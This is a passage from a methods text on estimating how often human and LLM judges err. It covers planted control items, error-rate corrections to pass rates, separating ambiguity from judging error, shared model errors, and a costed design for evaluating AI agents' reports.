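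The control items don't need the same mix of good and bad outputs as the real items, because the formula uses separate error rates for good and bad outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by changing the share of good outputs in the set used to measure the judge's errors. The average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points.

### When the error rates come from easier items

The formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable on the control items and the real reports. Suppose the flaws in the real reports are subtler than the planted ones, and the judge wrongly passes 44% of the flawed real reports instead of 8%. The true pass rate is then (0.71 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44 − 0.02), or 50%. A researcher who used the error rates from the control items would report 70%.

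The confidence interval would not reveal this. As the false-pass rate rises from 4.1% to 15.0%, the limits of the earlier interval, the corrected pass rate would fall only from about 71% to about 67%.

The correction can even make the estimate worse. The Qwen2.5-72B judge passed 32% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's. If the stronger model is right 60% of the time and the judge fails 5% of correct answers, the judge will pass about 90% of the stronger model's answers. Correcting this with the 32% rate gives 92%, which is further from the true 60%. The estimate rises because, under the 32% rate, a 90% pass rate implies that few answers are wrong and that most of the judge's errors are correct answers it failed.

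Using the correct false-pass rate of 83% would give the right answer, but the denominator would be only 0.12, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by about eight points. With little data, the corrected rate can be impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a judge of film recommendations came from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The judge's overall error rate also varied between datasets, from 2.3% for films to 21.8% for Amazon products.

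Correcting two AI systems' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind after the correction (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, for which the correction's denominator was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

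Measuring error rates separately for each system removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method starts with human verdicts on a sample of each system's answers and uses the judge only to refine them. It got the direction right but put Gemma about 15 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each system and weakening the conclusion when it is small or differs between systems.

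### How much of a model's error comes from the task

The pass-rate correction assumes that every output has one correct verdict. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how much of a model's apparent error comes from tasks that don't meet this assumption. They proposed having careful people repeat the task. If people who understand the instructions and have plenty of time still disagree with the official answers, some of the model's apparent error may come from the task itself.

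The researchers used four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students with annotation experience each labelled 40 items per task, using the same instructions as the models. The students worked in batches of 20 with no time limit and were encouraged to take breaks between tasks. The researchers separated errors of one level on the rating scale from larger ones, because one-level errors often reflect an unclear boundary between neighbouring levels.

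For each kind of error, they estimated the part that comes from the task as

model's error rate × human error rate / (human error rate + model's error rate).

If people are wrong 10% of the time and the model 40%, then under the formula 8 of the model's 40 percentage points come from the task and the other 32 from the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the part attributed to the task differed by less than one percentage point between the two models. Xu and colleagues took this as support for their method, since a better model can't make an ambiguous task clearer.

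But the formula produces much of this stability by itself. If the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30% and people's stays at 10%, the part it attributes to the task falls only from 8 points to 7.5, whatever caused the errors. When a model and careful people are equally accurate, the formula attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task, which is odd. It also doesn't account for whether people and the model were wrong about the same items.

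The careful conditions should reduce lapses, but the students may still have found some items too difficult, and some official answers may be wrong. A few undisputed control items among the 40 would have measured only the remaining lapses.

### Disagreement among models as a sign of ambiguity

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses disagreement among models to find ambiguous texts. The three researchers repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or contains negative campaigning. For each study, they and 13 models independently labelled the same 100 texts with the same instructions. They also recruited 165 crowd workers to label smaller samples.

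Models disagreed more often on the texts that divided the researchers. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 7.5% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% when they were split. In the other seven studies, the figures were 8.5% and 24%.

For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues also asked five subject experts to label the ten texts from each that the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least.

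| Agreement | Texts where models agreed most | Texts where models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 93% | 60% |
| Between the three researchers | 93% | 60% |
| Between models | 99% | 57% |
| Between models and experts | 90% | 56% |

This is good evidence that models and people struggle with the same texts, but difficulty could produce the same pattern as ambiguity.

The best evidence for ambiguity comes from a change to the instructions. For a study of how officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose. Familiarity may explain some of the researchers' improvement, because they had written the new rules and were labelling the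 same texts again. It can't explain the models' improvement, but clearer rules can also help with texts that are difficult rather than ambiguous. This test covered only one of the 14 studies, and two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

### When models share a mistake

Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a text is clear, because they may all be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may not help.

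Shared errors like these make models disagree less, as in the earlier formula for correlated errors. But the three judges in *C2-Faith* missed largely different planted errors, and combining them could have raised detection above 98%.

Some apparent shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that a specialised judge had made with high confidence and checked whether three language models repeated them. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation is that the official labels contradicted written criteria that clearly supported the models' answers.

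The expert check by Nakamura and colleagues gives little evidence that the models share errors. On the texts where the models agreed most, they matched the experts 90% of the time, almost as often as the experts matched one another. But the check covers only 20 texts from two studies, and the models may share more errors on other tasks.

Shared errors also affect the bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose for studies with ambiguous texts. Researchers get the lower bound by counting every ambiguous text as a "no" and the upper bound by counting every one as a "yes". If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly "yes" and 200 are ambiguous, the share of "yes" texts is between 30% and 50%.

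Researchers don't have to read all 1,000 texts to calculate these bounds. They can use disagreement among models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then have people check a random sample. If the sample contains more ambiguous texts than predicted, the researchers raise their estimate of the total number. This accounts for ambiguous texts on which all the models agreed, as long as the checkers recognise the ambiguity.

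But the basic bounds also assume that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct, though an extension of the method relaxes this assumption. If all the models wrongly label another 40 clear "yes" texts as "no", the true range is 34% to 54%, and checking only for ambiguity won't correct the error. Control texts whose correct label is "yes" could show how often all the models make this mistake, but only for the kinds of text that researchers think to include.

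## Graded control items and bounds on the conclusion

Easy control items mostly measure lapses, so they can miss the ability errors that judges make on real items. The main remedy is to add harder control items that still have only one correct verdict. Researchers can measure how quickly errors increase with difficulty on these graded items and use the trend to estimate an error rate for the real items. If they can't build such items, they can still calculate how high the error rate would have to be to explain all the disagreement.

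### Hard items with one correct verdict

A hard control item needs a flaw that is difficult to find but easy to prove once found. For code, the proof can be a failing test that the judge never sees. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects, in which the first change introduced a defect and the second repaired it. In one pair, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises virtual environments. The change passed review, but 23 days later it turned out to fail in environments made with conda, a package manager. The tests for the repair fail on the first version and pass on the second. Researchers could use the first version as a flawed control item, and the repaired version as a sound one after checking it for other defects.

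The original tasks didn't mention these defects, so judges who are asked only whether the change does what the task requested could defensibly say yes. Telling judges to fail any change that breaks a supported environment removes that defence without revealing the defect.

In mathematics, researchers can replace a step in a sound proof with one that a proof checker rejects. An easy item might contain an arithmetic slip, a medium one might divide by a quantity that could be zero, and a hard one might apply a theorem whose conditions fail in a single case. Checkers also reject true steps that lack detail, so a flawed item should come with a counterexample.

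In a long research report, researchers can change a figure so that it contradicts its cited source. The correct figure might be in the source's abstract for an easy item and in a table on page 30 for a medium one. For a hard item, the report could take a figure that the source gives for hospital patients and apply it to all patients.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, hid control claims among the sentences that experts were checking in AI-written research reports, with four false claims for every true one. They made the false claims by editing real sentences to add the kinds of mistakes they had seen AI systems make, such as reversing cause and effect. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements, such as a specific statistic, and checked them against the cited source. The experts were PhD students checking reports on their own specialities, and their full pay depended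 on the hidden claims, yet they judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. A judge who called every hidden claim unsupported would have got about 80% right.

About a month after the judging ended, the experts saw the hidden claims and how the researchers had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Control items can therefore be very hard and still have verdicts that the judges accept once they see how the items were made.

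Hard items need more checking than easy ones, because a reviewer can overlook a second interpretation as easily as a judge can miss the flaw. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, then checked a sample of 40 and found that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected (95% interval 80% to 97%). If 7.5% of hard control items are invalid, they could account for a substantial part of a 20% error rate. Keeping a written proof of each flaw helps. McAleese and colleagues, for example, had contractors explain every bug they inserted as if they had found it in a code review.

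### Measuring difficulty without measuring ambiguity

Researchers need to place the control items and the real items on the same scale of difficulty. The most obvious measure, how often judges disagree, can't separate difficulty from ambiguity. If an ambiguous report splits the judges, researchers will match it with difficult control items and wrongly attribute the judges' disagreement to error.

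Item response theory, which test makers use to calibrate exam questions, has this problem when the right answers are uncertain. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, give the chance of a correct answer as

*c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + exp(−*s*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *s* is how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. The model estimates *b* from people's answers. This works for control items, since researchers know which answers are correct. But if the answer key for real items is a majority vote, *b* rises whenever people disagree, whatever the reason.

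Lalor and colleagues collected nearly 1,000 labels for each of 180 sentence pairs. They assumed that pairs on which one of five earlier annotators had dissented were harder than unanimous ones. But on 28.3% of all the pairs, fewer than two thirds of the new annotators agreed on any one label, which the researchers linked to ambiguity. Similarly, in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, the organisers re-examined challenging cases for labelling mistakes and found highly ambiguous items instead.

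Researchers can test a proposed measure by asking whether it would change if the instructions became vaguer and the output stayed the same. Disagreement among judges would change, and an expert's rating of the item's difficulty might, but the number of pages or files would not. Long reports may be ambiguous more often than short ones, but this isn't a problem, because the error rate for long reports would be estimated from long control items with one correct verdict.

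The measure used to grade items also has to predict errors, and plausible measures sometimes don't. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a financial regulation benchmark that graded questions by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of 12 models. Sentence length and shared words were almost useless when Chew and colleagues tried to predict which sentence pairs people would mislabel. Patel and colleagues graded 212 defects by how long they would take to repair, and put 125 of them at 15 minutes. AI models that attempted the original tasks succeeded and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time on average. When told about the defect, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so a defect that is easy to fix can still be hard to notice.

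Scores from a language model are not a reliable scale either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had a model rate the subtlety of planted errors. Judges' detection rates were up to 40 percentage points lower for errors planted by a second model, even at the same rated subtlety.

Li and colleagues also show why researchers shouldn't pick hard items based on the judges' own mistakes. On the full set, most of their seven model judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of test. One of their harder sets contained only items that at least one of these judges had got wrong, which guarantees a higher error rate. On another set, built without using the judges' errors, the judges were right 51% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

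Size and complexity worked better in the study by Yang and colleagues. AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger and more varied code changes, and more bugs that required looking beyond the changed lines. In a real item, researchers can measure size and variety, but not whether finding the flaw requires looking beyond the changed lines, because nobody knows in advance what flaw the item contains, if any. Grading therefore weakens the transfer assumption, but using the error rate from control items of the same size still assumes that natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones.

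### From graded errors to a rate for real items

Suppose the judges in the invented study get 5% of easy control items wrong, 10% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. The odds of an error are about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.25, so they roughly double with each grade. Logistic regression fits this kind of pattern by treating the logarithm of the odds as a straight line:

log(*e*/(1 − *e*)) = *α* + *β* × difficulty.

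For a real report halfway between medium and hard, the line gives an error rate of about 14%. For a report one grade harder than any control item, it gives about 35%, but this is a guess because the data don't show that the trend continues. The line also falls towards zero for very easy items, but judges still make occasional mistakes on these, so researchers with enough data should add a minimum error rate.

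They should then calculate the disagreement from error for each grade, using the formula 2*e*(1 − *e*), and average the results. If 20% of the real reports are easy, 50% medium and 30% hard, errors would cause

0.2 × 9.5% + 0.5 × 18% + 0.3 × 32% = 20.5%

disagreement on unambiguous reports. With 30% disagreement in total and evenly split readings, about 32% of the reports would be ambiguous, compared with 51% when the baseline comes only from easy items. This assumes that ambiguity is equally common in each grade. With enough real reports, researchers can do the subtraction separately for each grade instead.

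Sound and flawed items need separate curves, as the *DeepFact* experts' results illustrate. If the experts erred only by accepting false claims, they accepted 49% of the false ones. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported, so if the experts accepted 49% of those, they would misjudge about 13% of ordinary claims, not 39%. Sound control items can also be hard, for instance when a total looks wrong until the judge reads a footnote.

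### The break-even error rate

Even without graded items, researchers can ask how often judges would have to be wrong for errors to explain everything. If every item has one correct verdict and errors are independent, disagreement is 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to the observed disagreement *D* gives

2*e*² − 2*e* + *D* = 0,

which has two solutions. The larger one describes judges who are wrong more often than right. The smaller one is the break-even error rate:

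*e** = (1 − √(1 − 2*D*))/2.

For *D* = 30%, this is (1 − √0.4)/2, or about 18.4%. The break-even rate is about 5% when *D* is 10%, 11% when *D* is 20% and 28% when *D* is 40%. The formula works only up to *D* = 50%, because two judges who make errors independently at the same rate can't disagree more often than that.

The table shows how the conclusion of the invented study depends on the judges' error rate on the real reports.

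| Error rate on real reports | Disagreement from error alone | Ambiguous share if readings split 50–50 | Ambiguous share if readings split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 57% | 88% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 51% | 79% |
| 10% | 18% | 38% | 59% |
| 15% | 25.5% | 18% | 29% |
| 18.4% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The estimate falls faster as the error rate rises. Going from 5% to 10% lowers the even-split figure by 13 points, and going from 10% to 15% lowers it by another 19 points. The break-even rate is the same for either split, so researchers can report it without knowing how the readings split.

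An error rate of 18.4% is quite plausible for difficult work. It is almost the same as the 18.5% in the earlier example of difficult reports, and less than half the rate at which the *DeepFact* experts misjudged hidden claims. If judges tend to miss the same flaws, however, more errors are needed to produce the same disagreement. With a correlation of 0.3 between two judges' errors, the break-even rate rises to about 31%. (Large differences between judges can lower it slightly.)

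Researchers should therefore report a range instead of a single figure. In the invented study, they could write that about 18% to 51% of reports are ambiguous if judges are wrong on 5% to 15% of them and readings split evenly, and that an error rate of 18.4% would explain all the disagreement. The range should err on the wide side. Nakamura and colleagues similarly note that wrongly treating a clear text as ambiguous only widens their bounds, while missing an ambiguous one can make them too narrow.

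### Asking the same judge again

Repeating a real item shows how consistent a judge is, even if nobody knows the correct verdict. If a judge would always give the same verdict on an item except for random lapses that reverse 5% of verdicts, the first and second verdicts will differ on 9.5% of items. If judges change their verdicts about as often on real reports as on easy control items, lapses are probably no more common on the real reports. This comparison directly tests part of the transfer assumption.

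A judge who overlooks a wrong total once may overlook it again, so repeating items doesn't reveal most ability errors. Ambiguity can also cause reversals. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one person might reasonably give different answers on different days about whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. Judges who remember their first verdict will look more consistent than they are.

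When Huang and colleagues had experts judge ordinary claims again after about a month, 92.7% of the verdicts matched the earlier ones. Random lapses on just under 4% of verdicts would produce the 7.3% that changed. Yet the same experts had been wrong on 9.1% of the hidden claims in the last round of judging. They could also see verdicts and reasons from AI agents both times, which probably made them more consistent.

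Judges can also review their earlier verdicts alongside the evidence, which extends the VariErr procedure. In the first review round of *DeepFact*, experts saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons for each claim. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, and it reached 90.9% after two more rounds with better agents. A disagreement probably came from an error if it disappears when both judges see the relevant page, and is more likely to reflect ambiguity if it remains. However, judges can be stubborn or give in too easily. In *DeepFact*'s first round, when the expert was right and the agent was wrong, the expert switched to the wrong verdict about one time in six.

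Graders' written reasons can show what a remaining disagreement is about. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded claims by an AI agent that ran measurements on quantum devices. They gave exactly the same grade to only 45% of the 53 claims they both scored. Their notes showed that one lowered grades for poor data before considering the agent's reasoning, while the other graded the reasoning and noted any missing caveat. A rule about poor data might resolve that difference, but more careful reading wouldn't have.

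### A design for long agentic tasks

Suppose AI agents produce 60 packages, each with a financial model and a long report, and ten judges assess whether the packages are fit to send. Four judges see each package, so each judge gives 24 verdicts on real packages. Under the instructions, a package is unfit if any figure in the report contradicts the model. Researchers grade both real and control packages by the number of figures a judge must trace to another file.

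Each judge also gets 12 control items (two easy, four medium and six hard). There are more hard items because higher error rates are harder to measure precisely and matter most near the break-even rate. If four judges see each control item, the study needs five easy, ten medium and 15 hard ones. About half the items in each grade should be sound. In the flawed ones, researchers should choose at random which figure to change, so that they don't favour conspicuous places.

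The control items should be separate packages, since planting a flaw in a real package would invalidate the verdict on it. Researchers should mix the control items in at random, but put equal numbers of each grade in the first and second halves of a judge's work. Huang and colleagues saw annotators' attention decline over long sessions, so if a judge saw all the hard items last, those items would seem harder than they are.

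If each verdict takes an hour, the judges' time adds up as follows.

| Work | Hours per judge | Hours for ten judges |
|---|---|---|
| 24 real packages | 24 | 240 |
| 12 control packages | 12 | 120 |
| 3 real packages again, a month later | 3 | 30 |
| Review of 4 disputed verdicts, 15 minutes each | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 400 |

At $30 an hour, roughly what Huang and colleagues paid, judging would cost $12,000, including $3,600 for the control items. Building and checking each of the 30 control packages might take another four hours.

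The results will still be imprecise. If judges make 12 errors in the 60 hard control judgments, the Wilson interval for their error rate on that grade runs from 12% to 32%. With the error rates and mix of grades from the earlier example, this uncertainty alone means the ambiguous share could be from 23% to 39%. Thirty repeated verdicts also allow only a rough check on lapses.

Before judging starts, the researchers should fix the instructions, the correct verdict and proof for each control item, the grading rule, the rule for excluding judges and the splits of readings they will assume. They can also record predictions in a form they can't alter later, as *HERA* did by sealing two predictions with a cryptographic hash. They also need a plan in case errors don't rise with the grade. When this happened in the financial regulation benchmark, the paper left its difficulty labels unchanged and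 reported the failure. Researchers using the present design would do the same, but would also drop the fitted curve and report only the break-even rate and the sensitivity table.

The study report should give the number of errors and judgments for sound and flawed items in each grade, and the mix of grades among the real packages. It should also give the total disagreement, the break-even rate and the range of ambiguous shares. Readers also need to know how many control items the researchers dropped as disputed, and how many verdicts judges reversed or withdrew.

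### When only a bound is possible

Some tasks have no hard items with a single correct verdict. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from impossibility, where the item lacks the necessary information, and from subjectivity, where the verdict depends on values or opinions. An example of impossibility is a report that quotes an interview nobody else can read, because no instruction will let a judge check the quotation.

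Experts may not agree on which items they can check. In *HERA*, one expert ruled 24 items unverifiable and a second expert ruled 51 unverifiable, but only eight items were in both groups. The first expert had marked 32 of the second expert's 51 items as correct.

In subjective tasks, making a flaw subtler tends to make the item ambiguous. Everyone should prefer a good poem to a copy with half its lines replaced by random words, but some readers may reasonably prefer a copy with one adjective changed. The same problem affects judgments of whether a business strategy is wise or a design is attractive.

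Researchers can then measure errors only on easy items and report an upper bound on how much disagreement is due to ambiguity. In the invented study, ambiguity could account for between 0 and 20.5 percentage points of the disagreement, if errors are independent and at least as common on the real reports as on the control items.
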